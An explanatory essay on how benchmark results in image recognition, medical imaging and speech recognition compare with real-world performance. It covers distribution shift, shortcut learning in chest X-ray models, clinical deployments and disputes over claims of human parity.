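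"Accuracy on the Line" (2021) plotted models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on the original test. It used a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the point where a standard normal distribution reaches that cumulative probability. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the scale spreads out the scores near 100%. For many kinds of change in the data, the models fell close to a straight line. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the ImageNetV2 scores. For models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on new ones from 2016 to 2018, it accounted for 98.4%. Models trained on less data or stopped early in training were lower on the same line.

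Recht and colleagues had already suggested a simple model that would produce such a line. In it, each picture has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill *s*, and the classifier labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). On a probit scale, accuracy rises in a straight line with skill on every test, so the scores on any two tests also lie on a line. Raising μ makes a test harder and lowers every classifier's score without changing their ranking.

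ImageNet results in the 2010s were therefore a good guide to how networks would rank on other photographs, and falling error rates did mean that newer networks were better at recognising things. But forecasters who expected the same error rate on photographs from other sources were wrong.

The line also suggests that reliability improves more slowly on the new test than on the old one. Drawn through the ImageNet scores of AlexNet and PNASNet, it gives a rough projection for accuracies that no system had reached. An error rate of 10% on the old test would correspond to about 18% on the new one, 1% to about 3%, and 0.1% to about 0.5%. Each nine gained on the old test would correspond to about eight-tenths of a nine on the new one. On ObjectNet, where the gap is far larger, the first nine (90% accuracy) would be much further away.

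### Where the line fails

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can break down completely. One exception Miller and colleagues found is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images that models check for tumours. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also greatly weakened the relationship.

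Models with higher test scores can even do worse on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the reversal deliberately, using handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut to the right answer that usually worked in training but worked less often on the new data. When some training labels were wrong and the networks trained long enough to memorise them, the networks with higher scores on familiar data did worse on the new data. With correct labels, or if training stopped early, higher scores again went with better results on the new data. ImageNet also has wrong labels and shortcuts, yet networks with better ImageNet scores did better on ObjectNet, so having both isn't enough to cause the reversal.

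The random-seed experiment is consistent with this. The line predicts the difference between a 57% model and an 83% model very well, but it can't distinguish between 50 copies that all score about 76%. A buyer choosing between two products with nearly equal scores learns little from the benchmark about which will handle poor images better.

### Larger models since then

The original ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet results are dated because they describe networks trained mostly on ImageNet alone. In 2019 Barbu and colleagues saw no sign that the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores was closing. A year later, D'Amour and colleagues tested BiT, a larger network that Google had first trained on 300 million other pictures. It scored 86% on ImageNet and 52% on ObjectNet. More varied training data had narrowed the gap considerably, from 50 points for ResNet-50 to 34 for BiT. Miller and colleagues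 likewise found that extra training data could move models off the usual line relating scores on the original test to scores on new data, although on several tests it only moved them further up that line.

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, have continued this approach. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) describes CLIP, an early and widely used model of this kind, as robust to natural shifts. It tests CLIP and its successors on pictures with misleading words added, on unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard, and on pictures that exploit the link between images and language. Models with comparable ImageNet scores differed widely in robustness on these tests. CLIP models lost a lot of accuracy on the last kind of picture, and a newer family, SigLIP2, did best overall. But these pictures are meant to be difficult, so the results don't show how often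 the models fail on ordinary ones.

People also use vision-language models for more than naming objects. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that most benchmarks still consist of everyday photographs with short English captions and generic questions, while users bring charts, documents, screenshots and medical images, on which accuracy may fall sharply. Question wording is another source of distribution shift, and few benchmarks vary it systematically.

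Even the ranking of models is less informative than it was. GPT-5.4 scores 77.6% on ImageNet's corrected labels, well below the best specialised classifiers. This doesn't mean it would be worse at recognising a chair on its back, because the linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on new pictures holds most reliably for models trained on the same data. A high score on ObjectNet would also be hard to interpret, since a model trained on much of the web may have been trained on the test pictures. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this in 2019 and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that developers could find copies in their training data.

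## Medical imaging: from the test set to the hospital

Radiology looked easy to automate in the 2010s because its images were digital, hospitals had archives of scans with written reports, and many of the questions had yes-or-no answers. Researchers have since studied how image-recognition networks tested on benchmarks perform in hospitals and clinics, where the patients, cameras and staff differ from those behind the test data.

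### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto team had won the ImageNet competition in 2012, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026), he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Some later accounts, such as The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), give only the five-year figure. Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton did not object.

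Hinton was giving career advice as well as making a prediction about software, and the advice was bad. A radiology residency in the US takes five or six years, so a doctor who began one in 2016 finished in 2021 or 2022 and entered a profession that was short of staff.

The prediction is harder to score. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy", as quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. But if he meant only image analysis, his career advice made sense only if that was nearly all of a radiologist's job.

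### CheXNet and its labels

A year after Hinton's talk, a Stanford team announced a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists" (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017, *CheXNet*). The team had trained it on ChestX-ray14, which holds 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients from one hospital, the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

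Four radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled 420 of the X-rays for comparison with the network. The team had no independent diagnosis to check the answers against, so it scored the network and each radiologist by their agreement with each of the other four readers. It measured agreement with the F1 score. If one reader marks *a* X-rays as pneumonia, another marks *b*, and *c* X-rays are marked by both, F1 is 2*c*/(*a* + *b*).

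CheXNet had an F1 score of 0.435 for detecting pneumonia, and the four radiologists averaged 0.387, a statistically significant difference. One radiologist scored 0.442, higher than the network. All these scores are low. If two readers each mark 50 X-rays as pneumonia and their F1 is 0.4, only 20 X-rays were marked by both.

A high F1 here shows agreement with other readers, which isn't the same as a correct diagnosis. A network trained on labels that software extracted from thousands of radiologists' reports may learn something close to the average radiologist's opinion, which tends to agree with individual radiologists more than they agree with one another. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history or a side view, which they would normally want. Later accounts omitted these qualifications. In 2025, Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* still described CheXNet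 as more accurate than a panel of radiologists.

The training labels also had problems. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 X-rays for each label in ChestX-ray14. He judged that 60% of those labelled as pneumonia could plausibly show it, and 50% by a standard closer to clinical practice. With one reader and 50 images, each figure could be off by about 14 points. One cause of the errors is that radiologists don't list everything visible in their reports. They may write only that nothing has changed since the last scan.

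Wrong labels can inflate a benchmark score, as they did for emphysema. CheXNet scored higher on emphysema than on any of the other 13 findings, yet Oakden-Rayner found that only 14% of the X-rays labelled emphysema showed the lung disease. The others mostly showed air trapped under the skin, called subcutaneous emphysema, and the labelling software gave both the same label. CheXNet had presumably learned to detect the trapped air, and it scored well because the test labels contained the same error.

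Test scores can also be misleading even when the labels are correct. Four-fifths of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax (collapsed lung) showed a chest drain, which is the treatment for it. A network could score well by detecting drains and then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

This affected the pneumonia comparison less, because the four radiologists relabeled the test X-rays. The comparison's main weakness was that all its X-rays came from the same hospital as the training data.

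### Models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it across three hospital systems. They trained versions on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both, and used X-rays from Indiana only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

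| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on a mixture of their X-rays, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital's X-rays separately. The score on the mixture was higher because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of NIH's. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the mixture.

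Networks can easily learn to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell emergency patients from ward patients every time, because the two departments used different makes of scanner.

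An experiment confirmed that the models were exploiting this. The researchers assembled training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With an even split, the model scored 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on the mixture and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

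Most of the drop from 0.931 on the mixture to 0.815 in Indiana comes from the inflated first figure rather than the move to a new hospital. The model did at least as well in Indiana as at either of the hospitals it was trained on, and it did better in Indiana than the models trained on a single hospital. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so these differences could be due to chance.

Even at its own hospital, the NIH model was far from useful for screening. When set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, it also flagged three-quarters of the X-rays without pneumonia, and only 1.5% of the X-rays it flagged showed pneumonia.

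### COVID-19 models

In 2020 many researchers collected data in a way that made this shortcut almost unavoidable. They needed X-rays of COVID-19 patients quickly, so they took them from published papers and websites. The X-rays of patients without it came from older collections such as ChestX-ray14. Any difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. When the researchers swapped only the left and right markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a healthy one, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the healthy image rose about a millionfold.

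Better data collection helped less than the researchers expected. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, which all came from one region, also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere. Testing a network at a new hospital may not reveal a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. For example, the networks used the patient's position in the frame as a clue, and in both collections that position differed between COVID-19 patients and other patients.

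For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues searched for every paper on machine learning and COVID-19 chest images from January to early October 2020. They found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant and 61 documented their methods well enough to review in detail. The reported accuracies for X-ray diagnosis ranged from 88% to 99%, but none of the 61 papers described a model fit for clinical use. Forty-seven had tested their model only on data from the source it was trained on, and one that claimed to have tested on outside data had mistakenly used its training data. Several used children's X-rays as the healthy comparison, so a network could score well by telling children from adults.

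These were academic models made in a hurry, and commercial developers could do better. But a hospital manager who read only the reported accuracies could not have known that the models were unusable.

### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for diabetic retinopathy had much better evidence behind it. Diabetes can damage the retina and, if untreated, cause blindness, and software can look for the damage in photographs of the eye. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, 2018) tested the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, using international specialists' grades as the correct answers. The test included only images good enough to grade.

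Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then watched the system in use and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Before the system arrived, nurses emailed the photographs to an eye specialist and often waited one or two weeks for an answer. The system could give a result immediately, but its designers had programmed it to reject poor images, and the nurses often took photographs in bad light with dozens of patients waiting. *MIT Technology Review*, reporting on the study, said the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

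A patient whose image the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong. Slow internet connections caused more delay, because the system sent each image away for processing. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

A system should refuse to grade a blurred image if it would otherwise give a wrong diagnosis, but accuracy measured on gradable images leaves out the refusals. If a system rejects a fifth of images and correctly grades 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only about three-quarters of all the images.

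The system remained accurate in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reports a study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, in which the system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, considered the study's findings on delivering care more valuable than its accuracy figures. The remaining problems were with lighting, cameras, connections and referrals.

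### Two generations of software for mammograms

Radiologists had already seen software do well in tests and then disappoint in use. In the 1990s, companies developed software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and in trials radiologists with the software did better than radiologists alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying for it in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of American mammograms, according to Works in Progress.

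The benefit of computer-aided detection software for mammograms didn't appear in practice. In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. A review of 27 studies found that the software increased callbacks by 10% without increasing the number of cancers detected, while having a second person read the mammograms led to more cancers being found and slightly fewer callbacks. Medicare stopped paying extra for use of the software in 2018.

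The software changed how doctors read mammograms. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists who read mammograms with the software's marks found about half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without marks found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because doctors took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

Radiologists who have seen the software's answer no longer judge the scan independently, which undermines a natural argument for combining people and machines. In Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines software that finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90%, and points out that the radiologists would still catch some that the software missed. Together they would miss just 0.5%, but only if their misses were independent.

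Human scores on test sets may also be poor guides to performance in practice. Works in Progress cites a study of 27 mammogram readers whose accuracy on a standard test set was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy on real patients. If so, a machine said to have reached human parity has matched a score that doesn't predict how well the same people do their work.

Newer software has done much better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two ways of reading mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, the usual practice in Sweden. In the other, a neural network gave each mammogram a risk score, and one radiologist read all but the riskiest, which went to two. Radiologists in this group could also see what the software had marked. They detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the other group, with 44% fewer readings.

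Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and are often ones that screening missed. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was no worse. With fewer than 100 interval cancers in each group, the 12% reduction could be due to chance.

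The MASAI trial is the best evidence that medical image recognition can work as well in practice as its test results suggested. Better networks are probably part of the reason, but the trial also used the software differently from the 1990s products. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software was used to decide which ones needed a second reader. The trial's design can't separate the effect of this change from the effect of better networks.

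### Software that reads alone

In 2018 the FDA cleared IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic retinopathy without a doctor looking at the image. In the trial behind the decision, it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result to about 91% of the others. Missing 13% would be intolerable in a car's pedestrian detector, but diabetic retinopathy usually develops over years, so a yearly test gives many of the missed patients another chance, and many would otherwise have had no test.

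Works in Progress describes narrow conditions of use. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the clinic must supply two sharp photographs centred on the correct part of the retina. If glare or poor focus spoils the photographs, the software must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. These conditions resemble a driverless car's operational design domain. The manufacturer accepts liability for wrong results if the clinic has followed the rules.

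In 2022, European regulators certified ChestLink, a chest X-ray system from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that uses a similar idea. It issues a report by itself only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. In a Danish evaluation of X-rays from 1,529 patients, published in *Radiology* in 2023, ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones, while the radiologists' original reports had caught 72%.

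The software achieved this sensitivity by being cautious, which limits how much work it saves. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8% of all the X-rays, normal and abnormal. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, so one in 13 of the X-rays it would have reported as normal was abnormal. Only one of the ten had a critical finding.

### The radiologist's job

Radiologists also consult other doctors, supervise scans, teach, and sometimes operate on patients. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals that found staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If that figure is typical, software that did all the interpreting would let the same staff do about 1.6 times as much work but would not replace them.

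The 36% may be too low for the radiologists people have in mind. A reader of the article objected that the study's working day included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures, and many radiologists don't do the last two. Conversations with colleagues made up only about 18%. Some jobs are almost entirely reading. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of the software company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift.

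The work involved in reading a scan is clearer evidence than radiologists' working hours that recognition is not most of the job. After recognising a spot on the lung, a radiologist has to compare the scan with earlier ones, weigh it against the patient's history and decide what matters to the doctor who ordered it.

The variety of possible findings is another obstacle. According to Smithsonian magazine, the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled devices by early 2026, three-quarters of them for radiology. Most radiology models look for one finding in one type of scan. Works in Progress estimates that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. Developers need many labelled examples of a condition, so they start with common conditions. A radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

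General-purpose models could remove the need for a separate product for each finding. Radiology's Last Exam, published in September 2025, tested them on 50 difficult cases. Experienced radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best AI model tested, 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, above the trainees, and later models may well have closed the rest of the gap with experienced radiologists. But like the tests of driving models on rare scenes, this one doesn't measure the error rate in everyday work.

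### Employment and pay

Demand for radiologists has kept growing. The number working in the US rose about 10% in ten years, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Works in Progress puts average pay at $520,000, up 48% since 2015, though most of that increase was inflation, as consumer prices rose by about 36%. Residency programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025. In May 2026, 1,470 of the 7,469 job advertisements for radiologists had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic, which develops its own AI tools, has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

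These figures show that Hinton's career advice was wrong, but they are weak evidence about what software can do, because a profession can keep growing while machines take over part of its work. Radiologists' total caseload rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, faster than the number of radiologists, so each one is reading more. Cheaper reading can also increase demand. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, which raised radiologists' productivity at one Vancouver hospital by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT scans. American use of imaging per insured patient rose 60% from 2000 to 2008.

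### Technical, legal and economic limits

Some barriers would remain even if software never made a mistake. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Many malpractice policies cover only diagnoses that a doctor has approved, and one insurer offers an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

But the insurers' caution has a technical basis. They fear that one faulty program could harm many patients before anyone noticed. Errors clustered in the same way in Waymo's fleet. For much the same reason, the FDA requires developers of autonomous tools to prove that the software will reject images it can't handle. Better evidence of reliability would probably make insurers less cautious and the FDA less strict.

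The law can't explain why the mammogram software of the 1990s failed to find more cancer, since the software had official approval, public funding and most of the market. Today, tools that assist a radiologist face fewer legal obstacles than autonomous ones, yet only 19% of respondents in a 2025 survey who were trying out or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. For autonomous reading of ordinary American scans, by contrast, payment rules have prevented the large-scale trial that would show whether the technology is ready.

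That gap in the evidence underlies a 2026 dispute over replacing radiologists with AI. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." In *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, Seth says that supporters of replacement cite lower costs and AI's performance in screening mammography, and see regulation as the obstacle. He replies that most tools detect a single finding, that nobody has settled who is liable when the tools err, and that radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs. He still thinks it highly likely that autonomous reading will become viable. Both men have a stake in the dispute, since Katz has a budget to balance and Seth is a radiologist employed by Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists.

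Katz's case is strongest in mammography, and the MASAI trial supports part of it. But the Swedish hospitals in the trial saved work by removing the second reader from most mammograms. American hospitals usually have only one reader, and the trial did not test removing that one.

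## Speech recognition: human parity on one test and errors in use

Speech recognition reached ordinary users much sooner than driverless cars or automated radiology. YouTube added automatic captions in 2009, and Apple launched its voice assistant Siri in 2011. Both came years before 2016, when Microsoft became the first research group to announce that a machine had matched professional transcribers. Within months, IBM repeated the measurement of human transcribers and got a different result.

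### Counting word errors

Software scores a transcript by aligning it with a reference transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections. The word error rate is (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*, where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and *N* is the number of words in the reference.

Suppose a customer says "I do not want the blue one so please send it back", and the transcript reads "I do want the new one so please send it right back". The system deleted "not", replaced "blue" with "new" and inserted "right". That makes three errors in 12 words, or 25%. All three count equally, although losing "not" reverses the customer's meaning and adding "right" hardly matters.

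In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), Awni Hannun, a speech researcher formerly at the Chinese company Baidu, pointed out that a 5% word error rate can mean an error in every sentence, if each sentence has 20 words and exactly one is wrong. If the errors fall independently, 64% of 20-word sentences contain at least one.

### The Switchboard dispute

Microsoft made its claim in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). The paper used a test from 2000 with two parts of about 21,000 words each. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic by telephone, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The system's error rate was 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. The system made about 20 fewer errors on Switchboard and 65 fewer on CallHome,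 and neither difference is statistically significant.

To measure human accuracy, Microsoft added the test recordings to the files it sent each week to a transcription contractor, without telling the transcribers that these recordings were special. One person wrote each transcript and a second corrected it. They heard the same short fragments as the machine, with only one speaker's side of the call, so they often lacked context.

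Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM asked for more effort from human transcribers in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Their contractor knew about the experiment, picked three transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each transcriber spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of audio, and a fourth person checked the results.

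| Who or what transcribed | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's contractor, routine work | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM took its best transcriber's error rates, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, as the human level. It concluded that machines could soon reach parity on Switchboard, but that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". Picking the best of three transcribers after seeing their scores makes human performance look slightly better than it was. But this doesn't explain the gap on CallHome, where even the weakest transcriber's unchecked work had fewer errors than either machine's.

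Two of the Microsoft researchers, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), replied in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. They suggested that IBM's transcribers did so well on CallHome because they could listen to whole conversations, which helps with unfamiliar words and ways of speaking. They also argued that human error is a "moving target", since IBM could have hired more people or let them confer. On a similar set of calls, careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. Whether a machine with a 5.8% error rate is better than people therefore depends on how carefully the people transcribe.

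The journal version of Microsoft's paper has a more cautious title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and accurately describes its human error rate as one for "commercial bulk transcription".

### What made the test easy

Of the 40 people in the Switchboard test, 36 also speak in the recordings that developers use for training, some of them in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues thought this gave machines an unfair advantage, because their models are good at memorising how particular people talk. Stolcke and Droppo checked the four new speakers and found that the system's error rate was 7.5%, compared with 5.9% for the familiar speakers, but the human transcribers' rate rose about as much, from 6.0% to 7.7%. The four were apparently harder to understand, though four people are too few to rule out a small benefit from familiar voices.

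The callers are also native English speakers on fairly clean lines. The test has a separate recording of each side of the call, so two voices never overlap. Hannun compared claiming human-level performance from this test to judging a self-driving car after trying it in one town on a sunny day without traffic.

Some of the remaining errors were in the reference transcripts, just as some of ImageNet's labels were wrong. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct the references, and they relaxed some scoring rules, such as the penalty for leaving out "uh-huh". These changes lowered the error rate of the best research system, from IBM, from 4.3% to 2.3%.

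Faria and colleagues also tested commercial transcription services. Two human services, charging $1.25 and $2.75 a minute, had error rates of 4.8% and 4.3%. Microsoft's automatic service had an error rate of 4.5% and cost about three cents a minute. Two other human services had error rates of 12% to 13%, mainly because their transcribers left words out. So even if the 2016 claim was premature, a commercial product had matched ordinary paid transcribers on Switchboard by 2022. The failures users still encounter must come mostly from speech that is unlike Switchboard, or from errors that the word error rate doesn't weight properly.

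### Current leaderboards

The best-known comparison today is the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, hosted by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that it covered 86 systems in March 2026. Transcribe, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, had the lowest average error rate on short English clips, at 5.42%, and the top ten systems were within 0.7 points of one another. On longer recordings, including interviews and earnings calls, Transcribe's error rate was 9.7% and the best system's was 7.3%.

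An average error rate also hides large differences between kinds of speech. A July 2026 roundup on gmagazine lists Transcribe's error rates as 1.25% for clearly read audiobooks, 8.1% for meetings and 10.9% for short clips from earnings calls.

Some of the leading models have adapted to the tests. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, examined 11 open models for Hume AI, a company that makes voice software. One of their tests was VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, in which about 3% of the words in the reference transcripts are doubtful or wrong. In one clip the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference leaves out "Thank you", and so did six of the 11 models. When the researchers had a generic synthetic voice speak the same sentence, all 11 models transcribed "Thank you".

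*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, reports that the affected models copied 18% to 30% of the wrong passages. Compared with never copying, this would lower a model's error rate on VoxPopuli by at most 0.9 points and its average over the leaderboard's eight tests by about 0.1 points. That is far too little to account for a decade of progress, but it is twice the gap between first and second place.

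Hugging Face responded to this kind of tuning by adding recordings that it keeps private, as it explains in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). The recordings include scripted and conversational speech in American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents. Adding them moved a Zoom model from fourth place to first, according to the gmagazine roundup.

### Noise, distance and overlapping talk

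People can follow a conversation across a noisy table. Researchers have tested machines on this since 2011 in a series of competitions called CHiME. The 2018 competition used recordings of dinner parties in real homes, with microphones placed around the rooms. The best system got about 46% of the words wrong.

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews 32 submissions to the two latest rounds, which also required systems to work out who was speaking. The best systems had an error rate of about 11% on office meetings, a large improvement, although the recordings differ and office meetings are easier to transcribe than dinner parties. The review concludes that spontaneous speech in difficult rooms is still hard to transcribe, even for teams that combine several large models.

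In June 2026 Hugging Face and the acoustics company Treble Technologies launched a leaderboard for speech recorded across a room, with echo, background noise and competing voices. It tests models on the same kind of speech close to the microphone and at a distance. According to the personal website page *FFASR Leaderboard*, when background noise is loud, models consistently make several times as many errors on distant speech as on close speech. This gap matters for smart speakers and meeting rooms, but much less for a phone held near the mouth.

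### Accents and dialects

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems made more errors for Black speakers, including Microsoft's, which was the most accurate for both groups. The systems got at least half the words wrong in more than a fifth of the Black speakers' clips, compared with under 2% of the white speakers' clips. The gap remained when both groups said identical short phrases, so the systems were having trouble with pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar.

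The interviews with Black speakers came from a public collection called CORAAL, which is now one of four collections in the Open ASR Leaderboard's test of long recordings. The best system's average error rate over the four is 7.3%. Its rate on CORAAL is therefore at most 29%, which would require no errors on the other three, and is probably far lower. This means error rates for Black speakers have fallen a lot. The leaderboard has no matching interviews with white speakers, so its results can't be used to tell whether the gap has closed.

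*ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) introduced a leaderboard that scores speech recognition systems on fairness as well as accuracy, using recordings that Meta collected from people of varied backgrounds. The paper describes the differences between demographic groups as still significant. A good average score can therefore hide that a product is dependable for some customers and nearly useless for others.

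### Errors that change the meaning

Hannun proposed measuring the share of utterances whose meaning a system gets wrong. If someone says "let's meet up Tuesday", a transcript of "let's meet Tuesday" contains an error but keeps the meaning, while "let's meet up today" could make someone miss an appointment.

Even when people and machines have equal word error rates, their errors aren't equally harmful. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, re-examined the transcripts behind Microsoft's parity claim. The human transcribers tended to leave words out, especially fillers such as "uh-huh", while the machine more often wrote a wrong word. On CallHome, it was 80% more likely than people to misrecognise words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs, and about three times as likely to insert them. Readers can often tell when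 a word is missing, but a plausible wrong noun is harder to spot.

The difference is less obvious than those percentages suggest. Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors to a speech conference pairs of transcripts, one human and one automatic, beside the correct text. The visitors identified the human one in 53% of 353 attempts, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Language models now repair many errors after transcription. In the review of the CHiME competitions, a language model summarised the meetings from each team's transcript. Summaries from some transcripts with error rates above 50% were about as good as those from transcripts with 11%. A high word error rate can therefore overstate the harm to someone who only wants the gist. The result is less reassuring for someone who needs a particular name, dose or date, since one wrong number may barely change an overall quality score.

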